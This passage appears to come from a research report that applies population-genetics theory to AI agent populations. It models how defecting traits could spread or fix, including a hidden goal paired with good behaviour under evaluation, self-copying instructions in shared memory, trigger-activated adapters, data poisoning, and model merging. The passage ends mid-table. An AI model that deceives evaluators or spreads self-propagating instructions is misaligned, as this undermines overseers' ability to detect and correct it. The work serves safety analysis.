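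Generating more variants always helps in their model, but with diminishing returns. For the easiest problems, the gain in speed grows roughly as 2 ln(n), where n is the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 adds no more than going from 1 to 10. For hard problems, the gain approaches a ceiling. Under clonal interference, the rate of adaptation also grows slowly with population size, for a related reason. An agent that tries a hundred variants of itself and keeps only the best one loses anything useful in the other ninety-nine. Combining the best parts of several variants would avoid this loss.

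The model cannot show how large that gain would be, because its individuals reproduce asexually and each one's behaviour is a single number, the probability of choosing one of two actions, with no parts to recombine. Lo and Zhao also find that selection on realised outcomes can eventually correct a population that has adapted to an evaluator's wrong target, though perhaps slowly. If the same holds for behaviours made of many linked parts, exchange could speed up the correction by making selection more effective, but only if the wrong behaviour reduces how often its carriers are copied.

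## Theory of rare traits: combinations that exchange breaks and traits that exchange carries

The theory of linked variants does not cover two kinds of defecting trait. A scheme to deceive evaluators may need several dispositions at once, so an exchange that removes one ruins the scheme. A note in a shared memory may include an instruction to copy the note elsewhere, so it spreads further when agents share more.

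In both cases, the outcome depends on whether the trait spreads while it is rare. Let R be the average number of carriers in the next generation for each carrier in this one. If R is below one, the number of carriers shrinks, and in a large population the trait almost always disappears. If R is slightly above one, R − 1 takes the place of the selection coefficient, and a single carrier's descendants take over with probability of about 2(R − 1) in the Wright–Fisher model. R is easy to calculate for a rare trait because nearly every partner in an exchange lacks it.

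### How exchange splits a combination

*Epistasis* occurs when a variant's effect depends on which other variants accompany it. In an extreme case, a trait has two parts, A and B, and gives its carrier a copying advantage s only when both are present. In an AI agent, A might be a hidden goal and B a habit of behaving well whenever the agent seems to be under evaluation. Operators would soon remove an agent that had only the goal, and the habit alone would have no effect.

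A carrier of both parts leaves 1 + s successors on average. If exchange with an ordinary partner splits the pair with probability r per generation, only a share 1 − r of those successors still has both. The combination therefore grows only if

(1 + s)(1 − r) > 1,

which is the same as r < s/(1 + s). For small values, this means that the splitting rate must be lower than the copying advantage. With an advantage of 5 per cent, the combination grows at r = 0.04 (R = 1.008) and shrinks at r = 0.05 (R = 0.9975). Even at r = 0.04, a single carrier takes over with a probability of only about 0.016, compared with 0.095 if there were no exchange.

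A trait with more parts is easier to break. Suppose that a fraction f of new copies have two parents and take each part from either parent with equal probability, while the rest copy a single parent. A two-parent copy with one carrier parent receives all k parts with probability 2^(−k). Because two parents share the making of each such copy, a carrier contributes to twice as many of them as it would have made alone. It therefore leaves 2 × 2^(−k) = 2^(−(k−1)) complete successors by this route for every one it would have left by plain copying. Together with the single-parent copies, the share of successors that keep the whole trait is

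1 − f(1 − 2^(−(k−1))),

and the trait grows if 1 + s times this share exceeds one. For k = 5 and f = 0.05, the share is 0.953, so s must be above about 0.049. The table gives the smallest advantage that allows growth in other cases.

| Fraction of copies with two parents (f) | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 1.0 |
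| 1 | 1 | 15 | 511 |

When exchange is occasional, the number of parts in a trait hardly matters, because most carriers copy themselves without a partner. At f = 0.05, the required advantage never rises above 0.053 however many parts the trait has, so exchange stops only combinations with a small advantage. When every copy has two parents, each additional part roughly doubles the required advantage, and a five-part trait must leave more than 16 times as many successors as its rivals. Universal exchange would therefore stop almost any combination of rare parts.

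The formula assumes that exchange replaces something. If an agent copies a note from another agent's memory, the other agent loses nothing and keeps its combination intact, so r may stay close to zero even when agents read shared notes heavily. A combination is split only if an operator builds new instances from parts of several memories, or if incoming material overwrites what an agent already has. The formula also does not cover plain averaging of weights, which dilutes every part.

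Gilestro draws the closest parallel between this theory and AI. In outbreeding depression, offspring do worse than their parents because gene variants from one parent work badly without the variants they usually occur with. Gilestro compares this to merging models whose skills are entangled. He reproduces the effect in a simulation of inheritance, but lists it as an untested hypothesis for large language models. Applying it to a hidden goal and the habits that protect it is a further step of interpretation.

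### Why a little exchange can be more dangerous than none

Exchange can also help create a combination by uniting an A from one copy with a B from another. *Waiting with and without Recombination* (Christiansen, Otto and colleagues, 1998) calculates the average time until a new combination of two variants first appears in a population. Shortening this wait makes little difference if exchange then splits the combination again.

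In a very large population, exchange splits the pair AB more often than it assembles it if A and B are each favourable but are worth more together than the product of their separate effects. Eshel and Feldman compared such populations with and without exchange and found that, after the first generation, the pair was always more common without it. Their model has no chance losses, so, as in Maynard Smith's infinite population, there is no shortage of combinations for exchange to correct.

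Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, studied finite populations, in which the wait for the first successful pair of parts can be very long. In their model, each part alone is neutral or reduces copying by a proportion δ, while the pair raises copying by s. Exchange creates pairs at a rate proportional to its own rate, r, and each new pair takes over with a probability of about s − r. The product r(s − r) is largest at r = s/2. For a trait with a 5 per cent advantage, the most dangerous rate of exchange, at which takeover comes soonest, is therefore about 2.5 per cent per generation.

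The size of the effect varies widely. In one of their cases, with 100 million individuals, s = 0.05 and a very small penalty on the separate parts (δ = 0.00005), the best rate of exchange cut the wait to about a twentieth of what it was without exchange, while frequent exchange made it about 200 times as long as without exchange. In a population of 100,000 with practically neutral parts, changing the rate of exchange by seven orders of magnitude changed the wait by only a factor of about two. For combinations of three neutral parts, the Emory University thesis *Quantitative analysis of adaptive evolution* likewise found that exchange can greatly speed up assembly at intermediate population sizes. Very large populations assemble the combinations without exchange, because single lineages acquire several of the parts while they are still rare.

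Altland, Fischer and colleagues (2010), in *Rare events in population genetics*, explain why population size matters so much. They assume that mutation is frequent enough for each part to be present in some copies at any time. If complete pairs still form rarely, the takeover has to wait for one that survives. The wait is shortest when the rate of exchange is r = s/2 − δ, an optimum that exists only if δ is less than half of s. By their formula, with s = 0.1, the best rate cuts the wait to about a third if δ = 0.005, but only to about nine tenths if δ = 0.025. If the population is so large that complete pairs form all the time, the takeover depends on how fast they multiply, and exchange only slows them down.

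For AI copies, the effect of exchange depends on how often the parts arise, not just on the number of instances. If both parts are mistakes that instances with the same weights commonly make, complete pairs will arise without any exchange, and exchange will mainly break them up. An intermediate rate of exchange is most dangerous when the parts are rare accidents that seldom happen to the same agent.

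A long period without trouble is weak evidence that a population is safe from such a combination. Altland and colleagues show that when complete pairs are rare, waiting times vary by about as much as their average. If the average is 1,000 generations and the times follow the exponential distribution that the theory predicts, the takeover has about a 10 per cent chance of coming within the first 100. Weissman and colleagues add that this calculation can greatly overstate the risk at the very beginning, because the separate parts need time to build up.

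### The barrier against frequent exchange, and how to get past it

When r is well above s, complete pairs fall apart faster than they multiply. The trait can then take over only if A and B each become common. If exchange shuffles the parts freely, a copy with A has fitness 1 + s when it happens to have B as well and 1 − δ when it does not. A copy without A has fitness 1 − δ with B and 1 without it. A therefore pays off on average only if the share of copies with B exceeds

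δ/(s + 2δ),

and the same holds for B with respect to A. With s = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this threshold is one copy in seven. Below it, selection pushes both parts back down.

The parts can reach the threshold only by chance, which almost never happens in a large population. According to Weissman and colleagues, the expected wait contains the factor e^(Nδ²/(s+2δ)). With the values above, this factor is about 1.6 million in a population of 10,000. Doubling the population squares the factor, so it is about 2.6 trillion in a population of 20,000.

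The barrier appears at a well-defined critical rate of exchange. For s = 0.1, δ = 0.025 and a very large population, Altland and colleagues put this rate at 0.0917, while the simple condition (1 + s)(1 − r) = 1 gives 0.0909. Just above the critical rate, the logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to N and to the 3/2 power of the amount by which the exchange rate exceeds it. A developer who relied on exchange to break up a combination would therefore get very strong protection slightly above the critical rate and none slightly below it. The developer would not know where the critical rate was, because it depends on the trait's advantage.

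Mass copying can also overcome the barrier. If an operator copies one successful agent that carries both parts until the copies make up a fifth of the population, A and B each start at 20 per cent, above the threshold of one in seven. Selection then favours both parts, and the trait spreads despite frequent exchange. An operator can make this change with a single decision, whereas a new combination in organisms has no comparable way to go from one carrier to a fifth of the population.

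Something similar happens when the parts are already widespread for other reasons. *Satisfiability and Evolution* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2013) considers traits that depend on many genes through any yes-or-no rule, such as "all five must be present". It proves that such a trait, if it has a small advantage, will almost surely reach every member of a finite population, even though every offspring takes each gene from either of its two parents with equal probability. The theorem requires the complete trait not to be too rare at the start. In a population of 10,000, roughly a tenth of the members must already have it. The result is therefore consistent with the table, in which a five-part trait needs s above 15.

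Suppose that 70 per cent of agents carry each of five parts, independently of one another, so that about 17 per cent have the full set. The full set gives an advantage of 5 per cent. An agent with any given part has the other four with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so each part has an average advantage of about 1.2 per cent. Ignoring chance, the share of agents with the full set rises from 17 to 90 per cent in about 110 generations. If nobody else carried the parts, the full set would lose more than nine-tenths of its carriers in every generation, even with the same advantage and the same exchange.

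k should therefore count only the parts that ordinary partners lack. A scheme to deceive evaluators may need a hidden goal, the ability to recognize a test, and the skill to plan a plausible cover. But if the shared base model already has the last two, only the goal can be lost, so k is 1 and exchange cannot break the scheme. The theory fits better where a trait needs several unusual changes, such as one fine-tuned adapter that recognizes a secret trigger and another that contains the triggered behaviour. None of the genetic papers discusses such cases, so applying the theory here is interpretation. It suggests that exchange protects least against traits that build on abilities all copies of a capable model already have.

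### Traits that promote their own transfer

*Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) defines these elements as genetic segments that enhance their own transmission at the expense of other genes, even if they do nothing for the organism or harm it. Exchange lets such a segment reach the next generation without being inherited by its carrier's own offspring.

If a trait reduces its carrier's copying by a proportion c, and each remaining carrier passes it to b others per generation, then it grows when

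(1 − c)(1 + b) > 1,

or b > c/(1 − c). A trait that costs 5 per cent of copying needs to reach slightly more than 0.05 new carriers per existing carrier. At b = 0.1, R is 1.045, so the trait spreads while it is rare as fast as one that raises copying by 4.5 per cent.

Hickey (1982), in *Selfish DNA*, used a population-genetic model to make this argument for transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in a genome. In his model, these elements can spread through a population even if they do major damage to their hosts. A sexual parent passes an ordinary variant to half of its offspring. In the extreme case, b = 1, an element first copies itself to the matching chromosome and so reaches all of them. While carriers are rare and mate with non-carriers, such an element spreads as long as it reduces its host's number of offspring by less than half.

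Without exchange, the element can spread only through its host's descendants, so harming the host also harms the element. Selection then favours elements that limit their own copying, as *The new biology* notes. Exchange weakens that restraint. But according to *Birth, School, Work, Death, and Resurrection*, elements that multiply too quickly within genomes become so harmful that they impede their own success. In the formula, c rises with b. An AI agent that only sent out copies of one note would reach many readers, but it would finish no work, and an operator would probably shut it down.

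Exchange also helps selection to remove costly elements, as it does with other penalised variants. *Asexual Experimental Evolution of Yeast Does Not Curtail Transposable Elements* describes both this effect and the spread of elements through exchange, and theory alone does not settle which is stronger in a given population. If b is zero, exchange only makes selection against a costly trait more effective. Under the growth condition, a trait is in effect favoured once b is above c/(1 − c).

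### Chance, removal and unequal costs

Tazzyman and Bonhoeffer (2013), in *Fixation probability of mobile genetic elements such as plasmids*, calculated how likely such a trait is to fix. A plasmid is a piece of DNA separate from a bacterium's chromosome that many bacteria can pass directly to one another. Tazzyman and Bonhoeffer found that a new mobile element fixes with probability about 2(s + β), where s is its copying advantage and β is its rate of transfer while rare. Transfer and copying advantage contribute equally because almost every other individual is a possible recipient at the start.

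A harmful gene can therefore fix without any help from useful genes. If a trait reduces copying by 1 per cent but transfers at a rate of 2 per cent, exchange gives it a net advantage of 1 per cent, and its chance of fixation is about 0.02, as for an ordinary trait with that advantage. Exchange instead reduces the advantage of a two-part combination that it splits. If the combination has advantage s and is split at rate r, its chance of fixation in the Wright–Fisher model is about 2(s − r).

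Carriers can also lose the trait. Bacteria sometimes fail to pass a plasmid to a daughter cell, and an operator can delete a note or reset an agent. If a fraction m of carriers lose the trait in each generation, the condition becomes

(1 − c)(1 + b)(1 − m) > 1.

*Evaluating the effect of horizontal transmission on the stability of plasmids* (Peña-Miller, Rodríguez-González and colleagues, 2015) states that a plasmid can persist only if its transfer rate exceeds the combined effect of plasmid loss and the reduction in the cell's fitness. With c = 0.05 and b = 0.1, removing 4.3 per cent of carriers per generation is enough to stop the spread.

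If removal is slower, the trait persists without fixing. As it becomes common, fewer targets remain for transfer, while removal continues at the same rate. For small values, the share of carriers settles at about 1 − m/(b − c). If m is 2 per cent in the example, that share stays at about 60 per cent. *Is cooperation favored by horizontal gene transfer?* reports the same pattern for plasmids, which reach an intermediate frequency when cells lose them and spread to every cell only when no cells lose them. An AI population may therefore be mostly defecting even if the trait never fixes.

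Shared memory can produce much larger values of b than bacteria do. Suppose 1,000 agents read a note each generation and 1 per cent of them adopt it and post their own version, so that b = 10. With c = 0.05, R is 10.45, and operators would have to remove more than 90 per cent of carriers each generation to make the trait decline. Reducing the number of readers per note would be far easier. If only five agents read each note, b is 0.05, R falls slightly below one, and the trait declines even if operators remove no carriers.

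*Variability of plasmid fitness effects contributes to plasmid persistence in bacterial communities* found that a plasmid needs less transfer to persist if the harm it does varies among hosts than if it harms every host by the average amount. Suppose a self-copying instruction reduces the copying of half of all agents by 10 per cent and doesn't affect the others, and each agent's successors are of its own type. If the instruction instead reduced every agent's copying by the average, 5 per cent, b would have to be above 0.053. But unaffected carriers don't decline, so any transfer at all lets the trait spread from them. In a mixed population of models, the model that a trait harms least could therefore be a reservoir from which the trait keeps spreading to the others.

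The AI trait that most resembles a mobile element is text that includes a reason or an instruction to pass it on. Later experiments with agents test whether such text spreads. A trait in a model's weights has fewer opportunities to spread because it cannot directly enter another model, but it could still bias the exchange in its favour. Under TIES merging, for instance, a strong disposition is more likely than a weak one to pass into the merged model. A disposition that raises benchmark scores could also lead developers to choose models with it as parents more often. Both comparisons are interpretation and do not come from the literature on mobile elements.

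### Cooperation that spreads by transfer

The same mechanism can work against defection. Many bacteria secrete substances that benefit their neighbours, and defectors, which save resources by not producing them, can outcompete the cells that do. Mc Ginty, Rankin and Brown (2011), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer and The Evolution of Bacterial Cooperation*, describe an earlier model by J. Smith in which a plasmid carries the gene for the shared substance. A defector that receives the plasmid starts to produce the substance.

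In their version of the model, a plasmid that causes cooperation can spread among defectors if its transfer rate exceeds the sum of the rate at which cells lose it, the reduction in fitness from carrying it, and the further reduction from cooperating. With their values of 0.0001, 0.15 and 0.175, the transfer rate must exceed about 0.325.

But when Mc Ginty and colleagues introduced a plasmid that lacked the gene for cooperation and transferred at the same rate, it displaced the cooperative plasmid because its carriers avoided the loss of fitness from cooperating. Letting cells hold both plasmids restored cooperation only until the arrival of a second noncooperative plasmid that could occupy the same cells. In a well-mixed population, then, transfer protects cooperation against defecting cells but not against defecting plasmids.

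The result changed when they divided the population into many patches. They assumed that cooperative patches colonize empty ones more often and die out less often than defecting patches. The cooperative plasmid could then persist and even dominate, despite being vulnerable within any one patch, as long as its noncooperative rival did not transfer faster. The benefit of cooperation went mostly to other carriers of the same plasmid, rather than to everyone as in a well-mixed population.

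An AI counterpart might be a correction that agents pass to one another, for example a note that restates the intended goal and asks each reader to forward it. The note could convert agents whose goals had changed. But if following it takes time or computing resources, a version that keeps the request to forward and drops the demanding content would have an advantage, and an agent that summarizes notes could produce such a version by accident. Dividing agents into separate teams and expanding those that do their intended work well would correspond to the patches. This too is interpretation, and it depends on whether operators can tell which teams are doing well.

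### When a transferable trait has several parts

A trait that promotes its own transfer may also need several parts, in which case exchange both spreads it and breaks it up. Suppose a note works only if all five of its statements survive, and each reader who passes it on rewrites it, keeping each statement with probability 0.8. Only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of transfers are complete. With b = 0.1 and c = 0.05, the effective transfer rate falls to 0.033 and R to 0.98, so the trait declines. If the note needs only one statement, the effective rate is 0.08 and R is 1.026, so the trait can spread.

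If agents pass notes on verbatim, the five statements stay together and both notes spread equally well. Rewriting or summarizing, as OpenAI did when it passed insights between groups of agents, would stop the five-part note from spreading in this example but not the short one. Summaries may help a short instruction spread if the summarizer mistakes it for the main point.

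## Theory of averaging and pooling: merged weights, pooled updates and shared training samples

In the genetic models of linked variants and combinations, an offspring receives each variant whole or not at all, which is called *particulate inheritance*. But if a developer averages a model that has a changed goal with one that does not, the new model receives half of the change. This is *blending inheritance*, in which offspring receive an average of their parents' traits. Darwin and most of his contemporaries wrongly believed that organisms inherit this way, but the consequences that Darwin's critics worked out apply quite well to merged models.

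### Jenkin's objection and Mendel's answer

In *The Origin of Species* (1867), a review of Darwin's book, Fleeming Jenkin argued that most "sports" (rare individuals with a new and useful trait) would die by chance before they could breed. A sport that survived would have to breed with an ordinary partner, so its offspring would inherit only part of its advantage. The advantage would shrink with each generation and after a few would be too small to matter. Jenkin conceded that if every descendant kept the trait at full strength, the descendants would soon replace the old species.

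Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas showed that traits can keep their full strength. In *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (2016 translation), first published in the 1860s, Mendel crossed plants from round seeds with plants from wrinkled ones. All the hybrid seeds were round. But when the hybrids reproduced, 1,850 of their 7,324 seeds (close to one in four) were wrinkled, and Mendel found no transitional forms. The hybrids had carried the wrinkled variant intact without showing it.

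Ronald Fisher, in *The Nature of Inheritance* (1930), calculated how fast blending would destroy the differences that selection needs. Let x and y be the two parents' heritable deviations from the population average, and let V be the variance, the mean square of such deviations. The child's deviation is (x + y)/2. If parents pair at random, the variance among the children is (V + V)/4, or V/2, so half the variation disappears each generation. Under particulate inheritance, averaging removes none of this variation, and Fisher found that chance alone would take about 1.4n generations to halve the variance in a population of n, or 14,000 for a population of 10,000.

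By the same calculation, if every new model is the average of ten unrelated parents, only a tenth of the variance remains after one round. Averaging removes less variance when the parents are similar. If the deviations of two parents have a correlation of r, averaging keeps a share (1 + r)/2 of the variance, and all of it when r = 1. Averaging therefore dilutes faults that few parents have much more than faults that most of them share. If a laboratory fine-tunes ten models on the same flawed data and all ten acquire the same unwanted disposition, their average has it at full strength.

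### Gilestro's proposition

Gilestro turns Jenkin's objection into a proposition about models that learn from other models' output. His inheritance model treats each AI model as a list of facts, skills and ways of behaving, each with a probability of appearing in a sample of the AI model's output. Each of N parents independently has a rare item from such a list with probability q, and a parent that has it produces it in a sample with probability p. A child then trains on n samples, which the developer draws either from one parent chosen at random or from the average of all N parents' output.

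The item's expected frequency in the child's training samples is qp either way. If np is much smaller than one, the chance that the item appears at all is also the same. Averaging makes the item N times as likely to be in the mixture but 1/N as frequent when it is present, and the two effects cancel.

Suppose there are ten parents, each with a 1 per cent chance of having a defecting behaviour that appears in one output per thousand, and the child trains on 100 samples. If the samples all come from one parent chosen at random, there is a 1 per cent chance that this parent has the behaviour, and if it does, the behaviour has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in the samples. If the samples come from an equal mixture of all ten parents, there is a nearly 10 per cent chance that at least one parent has the behaviour. Usually only one does, so the behaviour appears in one output per 10,000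 and has only about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in the samples. The overall chance that the child trains on the behaviour is about 0.1 per cent in both cases.

The cancellation fails when an item is common in the parents that have it. If the behaviour appears in one output in 20, a parent that has it will contribute about five examples to the 100 samples, although one is enough for it to survive. Averaging spreads the surplus copies over more cases, so the chance of survival is about 3.9 per cent, compared with 1 per cent with a single random parent. Gilestro calls averaging the safer choice here because he is thinking of useful skills, but it is riskier for a defecting behaviour.

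The proposition also concerns averages of output, while model merging averages weights. Gilestro applies it to merging only by analogy because networks are nonlinear in their weights, so shrinking a weight change to 1/N of its size need not make the resulting behaviour 1/N as frequent.

### Keeping the strongest contribution

Gilestro contrasts averaging with a *union* operator, which gives the child each item at its highest strength among the parents. This requires a verifier, such as a program that marks answers right or wrong, to identify the parent that holds each item most strongly. In his simulations, adding parents always improved retention of rare items.

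That is useful for skills but dangerous for defecting traits. The table shows what a child inherits if each of ten parents independently has a 1 per cent chance of carrying a trait at strength 1.

| Method | Chance of receiving any of the trait | Usual strength if received | Average strength over many merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random parent | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average of ten parents | 9.6% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
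| Union of ten parents | 9.6% | 1 | 0.096 |

With 100 parents, the union would contain the trait at full strength 63 per cent of the time. The risk is lower if parents tend to share traits, because each additional parent then adds fewer new ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between parents, Gilestro's formula gives 32 per cent.

Routing is the practical way to implement the union because it keeps every parent intact. TIES merging approximates the union for single parameters. A verifier that measures only task performance may select a parent's skill together with its defecting trait, but a verifier that can detect the trait could reject that parent's contribution.

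### Why dilution is not purging

Suppose a developer averages a model that has a deviation of strength 1 with an ordinary model, averages the result with another ordinary model, and continues in this way. The deviation is 1/2 after one round, 1/4 after two and 1/1024 after ten. By then it is very weak in this line of models, but the whole population may contain as much of it as before.

Jenkin undercounted the sport's offspring. In his example, 10,000 survivors produce a million offspring, and he gave the sport 100 of them. But each offspring has two parents, so the average survivor has 200. *Jenkin's "swamping" argument*, a reading guide from the University of Utah, credits A. S. Davis with pointing out an error in Jenkin's argument in 1871. In a stable population where every child has two parents, each member has two surviving children on average, so the number of carriers doubles each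 generation while the strength of the deviation halves. After ten rounds in a large population, about a thousand models each have about a thousandth of the original deviation.

If the rounds continue, every model will eventually have a trace of the variant. The variant has then reached fixation by the usual definition, although perhaps none of the models behaves differently. For a trait that blends, the trait's average strength across the population is therefore more informative than the number of carriers.

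Blending also makes selection weaker as the trait spreads out. Suppose a trait at full strength changes the number of copies by a proportion s, a weaker version has a proportionally smaller effect, and carriers always merge with ordinary partners. Selection then multiplies the total amount of the trait by

(1 + s)(1 + s/2)(1 + s/4)(1 + s/8)…

For s = 0.01, the total rises by only about 2 per cent and then stays there. If the trait doubles its carrier's copying (s = 1), the total never exceeds about 4.8 times its original value, or an average strength of 0.0005 in a population of 10,000. Under particulate inheritance, the same trait would take over at full strength about 80 per cent of the time. So even with his arithmetic corrected, Jenkin was right that blending prevents a lone sport from transforming a population.

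For a penalised trait, the formula implies that selection removes only about 29 per cent of the total when s = −0.16, the coefficient for self-directed instances under the moderate penalty in Lo and Zhao's example. The rest spreads so thinly that selection hardly affects it. Under particulate inheritance, a trait with this penalty would almost certainly disappear from a large population.

These calculations assume that every new model is a merge and that the parents are discarded. In practice the parents remain, so an operator can still run or copy the full-strength version.

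A trait can be purged from a population only by removing its carriers. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (2026) separates the effects of inheritance and removal in a population of agents whose prompts are merged. Each generation adds k merged children to a population of N and removes k agents, with the worst performers most likely to be removed. The change in average performance is k/N times the sum of three terms: what the children inherit from their donors, any systematic bias in the merging, and the effect of removal. The bias is zero when prompts are blended. If donors are also chosen at random and the mixing proportion is fixed, the inheritance term averages zero too, so only removal changes the population's average performance.

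The same formula could be extended to the strength of a defecting trait. Random blending would leave the average strength unchanged, and culling would lower it only if instances with the trait performed worse. A fall in average strength after several rounds of merging and culling is therefore not evidence that merging caused it.

The traces matter most if behaviour depends on a threshold. Suppose a disposition affects what a model does only when its strength is above 0.3. One merge with an ordinary partner reduces the strength to 0.5, where the disposition is still visible, and a second reduces it to 0.25, where behavioural tests don't detect it. If the developer then multiplies the merged changes by 1.5, as some merging methods allow, the strength rises to 0.375 and the behaviour returns.

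A threshold can also turn a minority trait into a universal one. Suppose the behaviour appears only when the disposition's strength passes a threshold between 0.2 and 0.4. If 40 per cent of the parents have the disposition at full strength and the rest lack it, averaging gives the merged model a strength of 0.4 and every instance shows the behaviour, whereas no instance does if only 20 per cent of the parents have it. Experiments with misaligned parents are needed to find out whether real models have such thresholds and where they lie.

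### Pooled updates and the number of weight sets

A pooled update is the limiting case of averaging, because every instance switches to the same child model and all differences in the weights disappear in a single round. Its implications for fixation can be derived from the Wright–Fisher model, but the result is theoretical and not a finding about real systems.

The N in the fixation formula is the number of units that vary, reproduce and replace one another. For traits in the weights, these units are the weight sets that developers update separately, regardless of how many instances run on each. A laboratory with 10,000 instances on three separately updated weight sets has N = 3 for traits in the weights and N = 10,000 for traits in the instances' separate memories. If it pools all updates into one weight set, N = 1 for traits in the weights. The numerator and denominator of the formula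 are then equal, so the probability of fixation is 1 for any selection coefficient. Gilestro's formula for drift is consistent with this, because it multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/n in each generation, which is zero for n = 1.

The table gives the chance that a change takes over once it is in one weight set.

| Selection coefficient | 10,000 weight sets | 3 weight sets | 1 weight set |
|---|---|---|---|
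| +0.01 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 1 |
| −0.001 | 0.000000000004 | 0.33 | 1 |
| −0.16 | practically 0 | 0.23 | 1 |

The formula is less accurate for very small populations, but an exact calculation for three weight sets and s = −0.16 also gives 0.23. Even a severe penalty does little to prevent fixation when so few weight sets compete.

Pooling does not make every kind of unwanted change more common. Suppose each weight set acquires new changes at the same rate. Ten thousand sets then acquire 10,000 times as many neutral changes as one set, but each change has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of fixation, so the same number reach fixation in both cases. For changes with s = −0.001, however, the single set fixes about 24 million times as many as the ten thousand sets do. Pooling removes the selection between weight sets that would have protected against these changes, so the developer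 has to control which changes the update process accepts.

If three of 10,000 agents have a changed goal, their work normally makes up 0.03 per cent of the pooled update. If the process gives more weight to work that scores well, and theirs receives 100 times the usual weight, their share rises to 2.9 per cent. Small contributions can also add up over repeated updates. If the three agents each push the shared weights by one unit in the same direction, averaging across all 10,000 reduces their combined effect to 0.0003 units per update. One such change is probably harmless, but the total reaches 0.3 units after 1,000 updates unless other contributions push back. A test that compares each version only with the previous one could miss this because each step is small.

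### Outside training samples as migrants

Gilestro treats training samples from outside a lineage as migrants. In each generation, a child trains on n samples of its parent's output and m samples from an outside source that stays the same, such as verified human-written data. He measures diversity as the probability that two random samples show different items. Without outside samples, drift eventually reduces it to zero. With them, and with m much smaller than n, it settles at a fraction

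2m/(2m + 1)

of the source's diversity. One outside sample per generation keeps two thirds of it, and ten keep 95 per cent.

The size of the training set, n, does not appear in the formula. If we trace two samples back, the chance in each generation that both are copies of the same earlier sample is about 1/n. The chance that at least one came from outside is about 2m/n, where m is the number of outside samples in each generation. If they reach a common ancestor first, they are identical. If one reaches the outside source first, they differ as often as two samples from that source would. The odds are 2m to 1 in favour of the source, whatever n is, so ten outside samples per generation preserve the same diversity in a training set of 200, where they are 5 per cent of the total, as in a set of a million, where they are 0.001 per cent.

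Conservation biologists have a similar rule for keeping small, separated populations genetically healthy. Mills and Allendorf (1996), in *The One-Migrant-per-Generation Rule in Conservation and Management*, recommend one to ten migrants per generation and warn that one may be too few for many natural populations. Schwartz and Mills (2005) note that the recommended number does not depend on the population's initial size. *The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators* argues that tracing copies back to their ancestors, as above, makes the result independent of the details of animal and plant genetics. This makes it more reasonable to apply the rule to training samples.

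The rule assumes that all samples have an equal chance of leaving copies. *Migration and inbreeding* shows that the required number of migrants rises with population size when the effective population size is far below the actual one. Training data could have a low effective size if a few samples are duplicated many times. If the effective size is a tenth of the actual size, ten outside samples have the effect of one, and the lineage keeps two thirds of the source's diversity instead of 95 per cent.

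Trained networks also copy imperfectly. Gilestro's image generator tended to concentrate on its most common outputs, and it needed about 10 per cent real data, compared with 5 per cent for the inheritance model.

### Verified samples and defecting samples

A population can keep 95 per cent of its overall diversity and still lose rare behaviours. An item with frequency p in the source appears at least once among m outside samples with probability 1 − e^(−mp). Suppose that one verified transcript in 10,000 shows an agent reporting that it has exceeded its authority. A developer who adds 10,000 verified transcripts per generation (m = 1/p) has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such example. The developer needs about 30,000 per generation for a 95 per cent chance. An example that is included can still be lost when the next generation is sampled.

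Preserving a specific behaviour takes less data when the examples show that behaviour. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of using the same amount of real data. Data aimed at one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while data spread over all ten preserved 7 per cent. By analogy, general examples of good conduct may do little to preserve a particular safeguard that agents seldom need.

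The count also matters when the outside samples carry a defecting trait. Suppose each generation adds *a* verified outside samples, which show the intended behaviour, and *d* contaminated ones, which show the defecting behaviour, and neither behaviour has a copying advantage. In the long run, the defecting share averages *d*/(*a* + *d*), regardless of the size of the training set. With ten verified samples and one contaminated sample per generation, it averages 9 per cent. With one contaminated sample and no verified ones, the defecting trait eventually takes over, because nothing brings the intended behaviour back once it is lost.

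Gilestro sees the same rule in an experiment on data poisoning, in which about 250 documents installed a rare behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on twenty times as much data. The resemblance is suggestive, but the migration formula describes a balance between chance loss and new arrivals over many generations, while the poisoning result concerns what models learned within a single training run.

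The share of outside samples still determines how quickly a lineage changes. If a neutral defecting trait is already in every sample, and the developer adds ten verified samples per generation to 10,000 inherited ones, the trait takes about 690 generations on average to fall to half. With only 200 inherited samples, it takes about 14. Enough outside samples to preserve diversity may therefore be far too few to correct a lineage in which a defecting trait has already spread.

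The share also matters if the defecting trait has a copying advantage, for example because an automatic filter prefers transcripts that show it. If verified samples without the trait make up a share g of the training set, a rare trait with advantage s grows when

(1 + s)(1 − g) > 1.

To stop a trait with a 1 per cent advantage, verified samples must make up about 1 per cent of the training set, or roughly 100 in a set of 10,000 and 10,000 in a set of a million. Ten verified samples in a set of 10,000 would only slow the trait's growth from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent per generation.

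## Experiments with bacteria and yeast

Biologists have tested much of this theory in microbes. Yeast goes through about ten generations a day in the laboratory, so 1,000 generations take just over three months. Researchers can freeze samples along the way and later compare the evolved cells with their ancestors. They can also engineer two strains that differ only in whether they exchange genes. In these experiments, a mutation counts as favourable if it makes cells multiply faster under the conditions provided.

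### Exchange at high and low mutation rates

If the Fisher–Muller effect is real, exchange should help most when many favourable variants compete. Cooper (2007), in *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations*, tested this in the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. He used the F plasmid, which can insert itself into a cell's chromosome and then help transfer parts of that chromosome to another cell. The control bacteria had the same plasmid without a gene it needs for transfer. To vary the supply of mutations, he included strains that lacked a DNA repair gene and mutated about 30 times as often as the others.

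This gave four treatments, with eight populations in each. Cooper grew all of them for 1,000 generations in the same environment and then measured their average gain in fitness over the ancestor.

| Mutation rate | With exchange | Without exchange | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43% | 32% | 11 points |
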